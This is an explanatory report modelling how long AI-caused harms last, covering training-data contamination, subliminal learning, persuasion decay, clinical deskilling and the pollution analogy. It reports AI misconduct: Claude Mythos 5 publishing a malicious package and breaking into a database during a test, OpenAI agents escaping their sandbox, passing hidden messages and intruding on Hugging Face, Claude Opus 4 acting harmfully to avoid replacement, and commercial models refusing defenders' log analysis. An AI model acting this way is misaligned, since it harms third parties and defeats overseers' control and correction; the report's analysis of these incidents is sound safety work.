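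Filtering with the open Pangram detector would remove only some of the AI text that enters training. At the detector's measured error rates, removing every flagged page would lower the AI share of English text from a third to about an eighth, and of text in other languages from 17% to 12% at best. Lowering the AI share of English text to 0.1% would require removing 99.8% of the AI pages. Developers can avoid the problem entirely by using only scans from before 2022, but then the model learns nothing about later events.

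### Traits hidden in unrelated data

One model may pass traits to another in ways that no filter reading the text can detect. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them. In one test, the share of the student's answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%.

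The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same base model, and generally failed when they didn't. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a short proof. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and J the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output. The teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about JΔ. Training the student to imitate that output moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the two changes is

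Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, whatever the data are about. A student with a different base has a different J, and the proof no longer applies.

This condition limits how far a trait could spread through the open web, because new models usually start from random weights. The main risk is inside a company that uses one version of a model to generate training data for another version with the same base. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is, attributing it to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The paper tests only open-weight models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes the models on which Cloud and colleagues saw the effect most reliably.

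### One error from the 1950s to GPT-4o

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a scientific technique. In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and two colleagues at Queensland University of Technology traced the phrase to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that later digitised the two-column pages read straight across both columns, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other.

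The phrase reappeared in 2017 and 2019 in papers by Iranian scientists, probably through a mistranslation. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. Snoswell and his colleagues gave language models passages from the original papers to continue. The older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did consistently, and so did GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers judged Common Crawl the most likely source of the phrase in the models' output.

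By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. Springer Nature had retracted one of them. Elsevier at first defended the wording in another and later issued a correction. The retraction and correction do not change the archives or the models. A developer could filter out every page with the phrase, but that would also remove pages explaining the mistake. This error is unusually easy to find because the phrase is nonsense and anyone can search for it, while a plausible wrong number could not be found this way.

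Retraction can be quick when an error is obvious. In February 2024 a Frontiers journal published a paper with an AI-generated diagram of a rat with enormous genitals and meaningless labels, and retracted it three days later after scientists mocked it online. But people often keep relying on a paper after it is retracted. In 2021 Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined about 13,000 citations of biomedical papers made after the papers were retracted, and found that only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction.

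### Flaws in AI-written code

The one-box model fits software flaws better than web pages. In 2022 Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated how long security vulnerabilities remain in large open-source projects before they are fixed. The average was over four years, ranging from about two in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. If programmers stopped introducing vulnerabilities and kept fixing old ones at the same pace, 90% would be gone after about 9 years at the average lifetime, and after about 16 in OpenSSL.

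AI-written code is too new for anyone to have observed such long lifetimes, but there is evidence of how often it contains flaws. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks, and 45% of the resulting code contained a known type of vulnerability. Veracode chose tasks where such mistakes are easy to make, so the rate for ordinary code is probably lower.

Early evidence suggests that AI-written code lasts longer than human-written code. Musfiqur Rahman and Emad Shihab (2026) followed more than 200,000 pieces of code in 201 open-source projects and found that, at any given age, developers were about 16% less likely to change lines written by AI agents than lines written by people. This contradicts the common view that AI code is disposable, but it doesn't show that the code is better, since developers may hesitate to change code that nobody on the team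 wrote.

In the one-box model, if AI doubled the rate at which programmers introduce flaws and left their lifetime at four years, the number of flaws in use would eventually double. But AI tools also find flaws, and if they halved that lifetime as well, the number would stay the same.

A fix in the original code doesn't reach every computer that runs it. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a component in a vast number of Java programs, fixed a vulnerability that let attackers take over a machine. Three years later about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to the software company Sonatype. A patch quickly removes the flaw from the current version, but old versions remain available and other software still downloads them automatically.

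### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

Programmers install ready-made Python code from PyPI, a public registry, and a harmful package there can spread within minutes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded one during a test. The model was told to break into a fictional company and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the test files, it found instructions for the company's staff to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI. It created a malicious package with that name and published it.

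The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automated security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In a later, more critical assessment, Anthropic wrote that it believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. One of these systems leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. Removing the package did not stop the model, which was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out. These are Anthropic's own findings, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

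An hour is short for such an attack. Marc Ohm and colleagues studied 174 malicious packages from several registries in 2020 and found they had been available for 209 days on average. Registries have since become much faster, at least with packages that many people watch. In November 2026 human attackers put password-stealing code into Microsoft's Agent Framework package, and PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The attackers uploaded a second version two minutes later, which stayed up for about eight minutes.

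The number of infected systems depends on how popular a package is and how long it is available. Mythos 5's package was new and had no regular users, so only scanners are known to have installed it. Microsoft's package has about 287 downloads an hour. At that rate, there would have been roughly 190 downloads in the 39 minutes that the two malicious versions were available.

Login details stolen by a package can remain usable until their owner changes them, however quickly the registry removes the package. TechRadar advises anyone who installed the Microsoft versions to change every password and access key on the machine, because going back to a clean version isn't enough. In Anthropic's case, neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by late July had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them.

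## How long the effects of AI use last after it stops

Shutting down an AI model and deleting its output does not undo the changes its use made in people and organisations. People may keep an opinion that a chatbot argued for, doctors may be out of practice at a task that software took over, and stolen data may still be in circulation. To measure how long such effects last, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again later, which few studies have done.

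### Beliefs and opinions

In an early experiment, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which tailored its counterarguments to each person's reasons. According to Nieman Lab, 2,190 Americans took part and their belief fell by 20% on average. The reduction was just as large two months later.

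Political opinions drift back much faster. In three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with a model that tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no such conversation. A month after the first experiment, which had 29,560 participants, the researchers questioned people again. They found that 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained on an initial set of ten issues and 42% on a much wider set. Remaining effects that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

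Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they compared several AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. They contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed political issues answered, a median of 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero.

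The last column of the table shows the time constant each result would imply if the effect decayed exponentially.

| Conversations | Time until follow-up | Share of effect left | Implied τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on conspiracy theories (2024) | 2 months | About 100% | No decay detected |
| GPT-4o on ten political issues (2025) | 1 month | 36% | 1.0 month |
| GPT-4o on a wider set of issues (2025) | 1 month | 42% | 1.2 months |
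| Several AI models on political issues (2026) | 10 months | 14% | 5 months |
| Human persuaders on political issues (2026) | 10 months | 5% | 3 months, very uncertain |

A single time constant doesn't fit the political results. If opinions returned to their starting point with a time constant of one month, less than a thousandth of a point would be left after ten months, far below the bottom of the measured interval. Most of the effect seems to disappear within weeks while a small part lasts much longer, as also happens with web pages and carbon dioxide. The share remaining fell from about 39% after one month to 14% after ten, which implies a time constant of roughly nine months for the part that survives the first month.

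This comparison is rough because the 2025 and 2026 experiments used different models, instructions and participants. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis of the 2026 follow-up, and nearly a third of the participants didn't answer it. However, people who had talked to an AI were as likely to answer as those who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead over humans, 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), persisted when the researchers adjusted for the missing answers. The evidence that some effect lasts for months is fairly good, but its size is much less certain, since the interval runs from 3% to 26% of the original effect.

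Nobody has established why the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted so well. One possible explanation is that someone who learns a particular piece of evidence is false has no reason to believe it again, whereas someone persuaded about tax or immigration keeps hearing the other side. The effect may also have faded after the second month, when the measurements ended.

These figures are for a single conversation, but many people talk to AI models every day. If the effects added up and 39% of the total remained after each month, one persuasive conversation a month would eventually keep opinions between 8 and 21 points from where they started. That range is probably too high, because people who already agree have less room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future work.

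An effect on behaviour can fade while its consequences remain. In the study's last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what people gave, but the charity still had the money from the first round. Similarly, a vote changed by a conversation still counts even if the voter returns to their old opinion within weeks.

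### Skills after the AI is switched off

The most direct evidence on professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Software can now highlight suspected polyps on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Researchers have warned for years that doctors could lose skill by relying on AI, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found direct evidence in only one study. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas during colonoscopies. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at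 least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

The researchers didn't assign examinations at random, and both periods were short, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain part of the drop. The doctors were also still using AI for their other examinations (in the one-box model, the source was still running), so the study can't show how long the loss would last after they stopped using it.

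*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations at three clinics, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure is easier to record than adenoma detection because it needs no laboratory test.

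| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level in an analysis that adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may also disappear after doctors stop using the software.

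The Norwegian trial can't confirm this. Nobody measured how the doctors performed without AI during the middle phase, so it isn't known whether they lost any skill. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software and may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced ones were still learning and averaged 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are still consistent with a drop from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Researchers have yet to measure the same doctors losing skill and then regaining it.

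AI can also leave people better at a task. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with the detection software did better in their later, independent examinations. With only six doctors, individual talent could account for much of the difference.

Students risk never acquiring the skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum. Some practised with their textbook and notes, some with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some with a GPT-4 tutor with instructions designed to protect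 learning.

The chatbot improved students' results on practice problems by 48%, and the tutor improved them by 127%, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had had no access to either program. Students who had used the tutor largely avoided this loss. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch" and so learned less.

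If the loss was confined to the topics in those sessions, it amounted to about 2.5% of the semester's mathematics (17% of 15%). The experiment doesn't show how long the gap lasted. Forgetting wouldn't close it, because the students lacked knowledge they hadn't learned, much as the soil at Hubbard Brook lacked calcium.

Recovering a skill therefore depends on practice as well as time, so the loss has no fixed residence time like that of CFC-11. Suppose a doctor needs 100 unaided examinations to get back to normal. At ten a week that takes ten weeks, and at two a week it takes nearly a year. A doctor who keeps using AI for every examination won't recover.

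### Whether organisations can return to earlier practice

There is very little evidence on whether a whole organisation can go back to working without AI. The three Norwegian clinics did, but under easy conditions. The software was an addition to a procedure the doctors already knew, the doctors had to switch it on for each examination, and its removal was part of the trial's design from the start. Nobody had dismissed staff or redesigned the clinics around it.

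Most real interruptions don't show much either, because organisations can replace one AI model with another. During the 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its users could switch to other models. In July, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the records of a break-in with commercial models, but they refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Because the company still had AI, the incident shows only that it could do without a particular supplier.

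The analogy with residence time suggests that going back to an old method would be difficult because knowledge of it leaves with the people who have it. If 15% of an organisation's staff leave each year and their replacements learn only the AI-assisted method, 44% can still work the old way after five years and 20% after ten. An organisation that goes back after a few months can rely on what its employees remember, but one that waits ten years has to retrain most of them, with few people left to teach them. Software, forms and contracts may also have changed.

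This is only a model, and real organisations can slow the loss by keeping written procedures, requiring regular work without AI or hiring people trained elsewhere. Researchers could measure whether organisations do this, and whether it works, by removing AI from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks at a time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack that Hugging Face was analysing came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many copies of the models, working as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack.

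The agents got out to the internet through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and also used it to leave messages for one another. By 4 July they had overloaded it. OpenAI's security team, which didn't realise what the messages meant, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. This erased the messages but didn't stop the agents from leaving more. When the tests resumed, the agents regained internet access and set up a new message board on the same day the rebuilt server went into service.

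| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised message to OpenAI's alert | 12 May to 19 July | 68 days |
| First unintended internet access to OpenAI's alert | 26 May to 19 July | 54 days |
| First code run on Hugging Face's servers to public disclosure | 11 to 16 July | 5 days |
| First code run there to OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible | 11 to 20 July | 9 days |

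Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Its alert system, which uses a language model, detected it in the week of 13 July. The intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. At OpenAI, the agents turned back to the company's internal networks and had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July, when a security alert finally led to an investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

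OpenAI could have detected the problem earlier. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says that its existing system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running on these tests. Much of this account depends on OpenAI's own investigation. According to Fortune (2026), the company asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster.

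Some of the damage was quick to repair. By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It found no sign that the agents had altered its published software. OpenAI isolated the weights of the research model, which it had never released. Other parts of the recovery took longer. Hugging Face was still replacing further passwords and keys as a precaution, and was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data. At OpenAI, some research was resuming slowly in late August, and other work was waiting for better safeguards.

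Data disclosure is much harder to reverse. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and some copied private test material into a public dataset on Hugging Face. The company can delete that dataset, but not the copies other people may have downloaded. Test material also loses its value once it is public, because a later model may have been trained on the answers. The owner can replace the test by writing new questions.

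A password and a document stolen in the same intrusion have very different residence times. The owner can make the password worthless by changing it, but the document stays informative for as long as its contents matter, which may be a few weeks for a draft announcement or a lifetime for a medical record.

### Effects that have no sink

Some effects don't decay at all. If nothing removes a substance, the one-box equation loses its second term and becomes

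dB/dt = E

Stopping the source then keeps B from growing, but B never falls. Deaths work this way. A population can regain its former size, but no later improvement in an AI system brings back the people who died.

An effect that fades slowly can look permanent for a long time. Lead in undisturbed soil, with a half-life of about 700 years, declines by only 1% in a decade. But people can speed up a slow process, as when they cover contaminated soil, retrain a doctor or revoke a password. If no process removes an effect, they can only prevent further cases or compensate for the loss.

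Temporary effects can also cause permanent ones. Suppose an effect starts at size G, decays with time constant τ, and causes irreversible events at a rate h for each unit of the effect. The total number of events is

hGτ

which is the committed exposure multiplied by the rate of harm. Suppose, for example, that a group of doctors has lost six percentage points of detection, does 100 unaided examinations a month and recovers with a time constant of three months. They will miss adenomas in 0.06 × 100 × 3, or 18, patients whom they would otherwise have diagnosed. A later examination may still find some of those growths in time, while others may become cancers. The doctors' skill returns to normal in either case. Halving the recovery time halves the number of missed diagnoses, so fast recovery is valuable even though it can't undo the harm already done.

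If an AI model helps someone work out how to make a weapon and that person posts the method online, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. The method then has no reliable sink, and the same is true of the weights of a popular open-weight model.

Even so, the harm that such knowledge can do may decline. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw become less useful as people install the fix, and eventually work only on old machines. No one can update human biology to block a method for making a virus more dangerous, but vaccines and better treatment can make an attack less deadly. In both cases the information survives, and the speed of recovery depends on how quickly people can build and distribute defences. Written instructions may also be useless without practical skill, which does have a sink, because it can be lost when the people who have it retire without training anyone else.

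## What residence time implies for correcting AI failures

Acid rain and lead in the air both declined after governments cut the emissions that caused them, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. This history could be taken as a reason to be relaxed about AI, on the assumption that if a system does harm, its owners can switch it off and the harm will fade. Some people instead expect that the first serious failure of a powerful enough system would leave nobody able to correct it. Both views depend partly on how long effects last, but also on other premises.

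### The argument from past recoveries

In its simplest form, the optimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Polluters did serious harm before anyone understood it.
2. People noticed while they could still act, and they stopped or cut the emissions.
3. The harm then declined.
4. People will also be able to notice AI failures, stop them and recover from them.

So people can wait for AI harms to appear and deal with them then.

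Several pollution harms have declined. BBC's *Climate change* counts acid rain and the ozone hole among the environmental disasters people have "almost fixed". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023), Solomon points to major improvements in smog, leaded petrol and herbicides. But the soil at Hubbard Brook is still short of calcium, and about a quarter of any carbon dioxide released today will still be in the air in a thousand years.

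The recoveries were also partly due to luck. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen noted that industry could have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, and he thought this would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before scientists were ready to recognise it.

Few people would defend the argument in this exact form. The most developed view close to it comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to rely mainly on resilience, which they define, following two legal scholars, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". This includes building early-warning systems, requiring companies to report failures and strengthening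 defences in advance so that failures do less damage.

They put those defences outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would rather improve spam filters and browser warnings than train the model to refuse. They expect the same defences to help against misalignment, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. They also expect companies to give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. They argue that if a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

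Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that research could show whether the risk is above zero at all. The uncertainty about the asteroid YR4 was similar. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the true chance was always close to either 0% or 100%, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different in their view, because more observation won't reveal whether it will happen.

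### The argument that some failures are final

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the opposing case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The part that bears on correction has these premises:

1. While AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, people can observe their failures and learn from them.
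2. Once a system is strong enough, a serious failure could kill everyone or leave them unable to intervene.
3. Nobody can test a safety method under those later conditions without running that risk.
4. A method that worked on weaker systems may not work on stronger ones.

So the method has to work the first time it really matters. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that current understanding of AI is nowhere near good enough for that.

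The book calls the two periods "Before" and "After". Its online supplement, quoted in a comment on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to making a colleague, Bob, dictator of a country. His friends could first make him mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople could still remove him, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he will do once he commands an army.

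One example in Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* is Mars Observer, a probe NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on the ground could reproduce eleven months in space.

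The argument applies to gradual disasters as well as sudden ones. Germany's army crossed into France battalion by battalion in 1940, and Yudkowsky points out that the French still had no time to rebuild their fortifications after seeing where the first battalions came through. The argument also allows that superintelligence could be safe. According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve the problem with enough trial and error, if they survived the errors.

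Yudkowsky and Soares also use the history of pollution, but to make a different argument. Shariatmadari (2025) reports in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that they cite leaded petrol and Chornobyl as cases in which people minimised and ignored a catastrophic risk. Leaded petrol supports both arguments, because the air recovered after governments banned it, but governments took half a century to ban it.

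### The delay before anyone stops a harm

How much that kind of delay costs depends partly on residence time. Suppose a source emits E tonnes a year into clean air and people stop it after d years. Each tonne spends τ years in the air on average, so the total exposure is Edτ tonne-years. The burden at the stop is Eτ(1 − exp(−d/τ)), and multiplying it by τ gives the committed exposure, which is still to come. Dividing this by the total gives the share of exposure that comes after the stop:

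(τ/d)(1 − exp(−d/τ))

The table applies the formula to a ten-year delay. The last column divides total exposure by the exposure that occurs before emissions stop.

| Residence time | Share of exposure after the stop | Total ÷ exposure so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.3% | 1.003 |
| 1 year | 10% | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 63% | 2.7 |
| 52 years (CFC-11) | 91% | 11 |
| 102 years (CFC-12) | 95% | 21 |

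Trial and error works best when people can see the harm from a mistake soon after making it. Regulators who look back after ten years see almost all the harm from a pollutant with a residence time of ten days, but less than a twentieth of the harm from one with a residence time of 102 years. With the longer residence time, a harm that still looks minor may already be 21 times as large as it appears.

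When a pollutant has a long residence time, people also have to wait longer to find out whether a correction worked. It takes about three residence times for 95% of the change to happen, which is 156 years for CFC-11. Measuring emissions directly can shorten this wait, as it did when scientists caught the illegal production of CFC-11, but only if somebody knows what to measure.

The real delay for CFCs was much longer than ten years. Chemists first warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, more than forty years after companies began making them. The manufacturers' trade group replied that the science was uncertain. Du Pont, one of the largest producers, said in 1975 that it would stop only after scientists worldwide agreed and regulators acted, according to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026). British researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, having first suspected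 their instruments because the readings were so far from normal. Most production in rich countries ended only in 1996.

The same formula applies to AI, with the number of flaws or changed opinions in place of tonnes. If a model writes insecure code for a year before anyone notices the pattern, and the flaws last four years on average, 88% of the exposure comes after the model stops writing them. If a chatbot shifts political opinions for a year and each shift fades with a time constant of one month, only 8% of the exposure comes after the chatbot stops.

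Those figures assume constant use, and use of AI has been growing. If emissions have grown exponentially at a rate a for a long time, the share of exposure that comes after the stop is

aτ/(1 + aτ)

For use that doubles every year (a = 0.69) and flaws that last four years, this is 73%, regardless of when the stop comes. Total exposure differs more, because each two-year delay adds a fixed amount when emissions are constant but quadruples the total when emissions double every year.

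In the cases people have found so far, delays with AI have ranged from an hour, for the harmful package that Claude Mythos 5 published, to the 68 days between the first unauthorised message from OpenAI's agents and the company's alert. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two other incidents that came to light only later: one in May 2026 at RubyGems (a registry of software packages) and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It warns that similar incidents could go unreported. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI greatly speeds up technological change, institutions won't have time for slow trial and error, even if they notice each problem as quickly as they do now.

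### Where residence time misleads

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Most of it dispersed within hours. The official count is more than 2,000 deaths in the first days, and later estimates of the total are several times higher. Many survivors have permanent lung and eye damage. Residence time alone would place the leak among the most reversible pollution events in history, because it measures only how long the gas stayed in the air.

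As Bhopal shows, residence time limits how long a pollutant can keep harming new people, but the injuries last for the rest of the victims' lives. The delay formula is not reassuring either, because the whole event was over before anyone could learn from it. An AI agent that disabled a hospital's systems for an hour could likewise kill patients, even if staff restored every computer by morning.

A burden can also push something past a point of no return while it declines. Suppose damage accumulates in proportion to the burden, and a system can absorb only a further amount M of exposure when emissions stop. It still fails if M is less than the committed exposure, B₀τ, and it does so at the time

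t = −τ ln(1 − M/(B₀τ))

Stored sulphur might leach from a forest soil with a time constant of 20 years, using up calcium as it goes. If the calcium left when acid rain ends can neutralise only half of the acid still to come, it runs out 14 years later. By then the stored sulphur would have fallen by half, so anyone who tracked only the sulphur would think the forest was recovering. An organisation that stops using AI could be in a similar position if its last experienced employees retire before they have retrained the others.

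Adding a sink shortens even a long residence time, because removal rates add. Carbon dioxide removal would do this if people did enough of it. If software flaws last four years on average under existing processes, and new tools alone would eliminate them in an average of one year, using both would lower the average to 0.8 years.

Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience consists of building sinks like this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they give the example of computer worms, which once did billions of dollars' worth of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and distributing fixes faster, and nobody banned computers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the change was painful and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search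 engines. They add that many schools, hospitals and power grids still have weak defences.

The recovery formulas apply only after the source stops. The owners of a CFC factory could lobby against its closure, but an AI system might itself resist being stopped. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being replaced. This shows that the behaviour is possible, but it is only weak evidence of how often it would occur elsewhere. A more serious problem is an error that disables the means of fixing it, which Yudkowsky illustrates with NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982 engineers sent the lander a software update to protect its battery, but the update overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates. An AI system that controlled the computers its developers use to monitor it could deliberately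 disable their means of correcting it.

Agents that copy themselves add a growth term to the one-box model. If each copy makes g new copies a day and defenders remove copies after τ days on average, then once the original source has stopped, the number of copies B changes as dB/dt = (g − 1/τ)B. It falls only if g is below 1/τ. With g at 0.05 and a removal time of 10 days, B declines with a time constant of 20 days, twice what removal alone would give. With a removal time of 30 days, it doubles every six weeks. The Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds at first, so people would have had to clean each infected machine within about 12 seconds on average to make the number fall. The worm slowed only because it clogged the network and ran out of vulnerable machines, although the fix had existed for six months. AI agents need much more computing power than Slammer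 did, which should make g far smaller, but they might also find new flaws when defenders fix the old ones.

### Which AI failures people could reverse

These cases suggest four conditions for reversal:

- Someone notices the harm while people can still act.
- People can stop the source, including any copies.
- Some process removes what remains, faster than it grows.
- The harm fades along with the burden, and no threshold is crossed on the way.

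The table applies them to the failures that earlier sections described and to the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

| Failure | Can people stop the source? | What removes the effects? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading political answers from a hosted model | Yes, within hours | Time, mostly within weeks | Largely, apart from votes already cast |
| Flaws in AI-written code | Yes | Fixes, over several years | Yes, unless attackers use them first |
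| Doctors' loss of skill | Yes | Practice without AI | Probably, but nobody has yet shown it |
| Theft of passwords | Yes, if someone detects it | Changing the passwords | Yes, for future access |
| Theft of private data | Yes, if someone detects it | Nothing reliable | No |
| Misuse of an open-weight model | No | Better defences, which reduce the harm | In part |
| Agents that copy themselves | Only by removing every copy | Removal, if it outpaces copying | Depends on g and τ |
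| Deaths | Often | Nothing | No |
| AI that has overpowered humanity | No | Nothing | No |

One incident can fall in several rows, as the Hugging Face break-in does with its stolen passwords and private data.

The optimistic argument is reasonable for most everyday AI failures, which are in the upper half of the table. It fails for the last two rows, where a faster response helps only if it prevents the harm. A policy can therefore work well for the common failures for years without showing that it would work for the rare ones.

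### Facts in dispute

The two sides disagree mainly about facts, and they agree on more than their titles suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can learn by trial and error as long as they survive, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that anyone could recover from extinction.

One question is whether smaller failures would come first. An alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* thinks they would. He expects companies to promote each generation of AI from an intern's work to a manager's, and argues that a model with hostile aims would have to hide them perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at everything else. If humanity failed, he writes, it would be because it "had many shots and missed them all". He accepts that if AI systems throughout the economy all turned malicious at once, they might cause human extinction.

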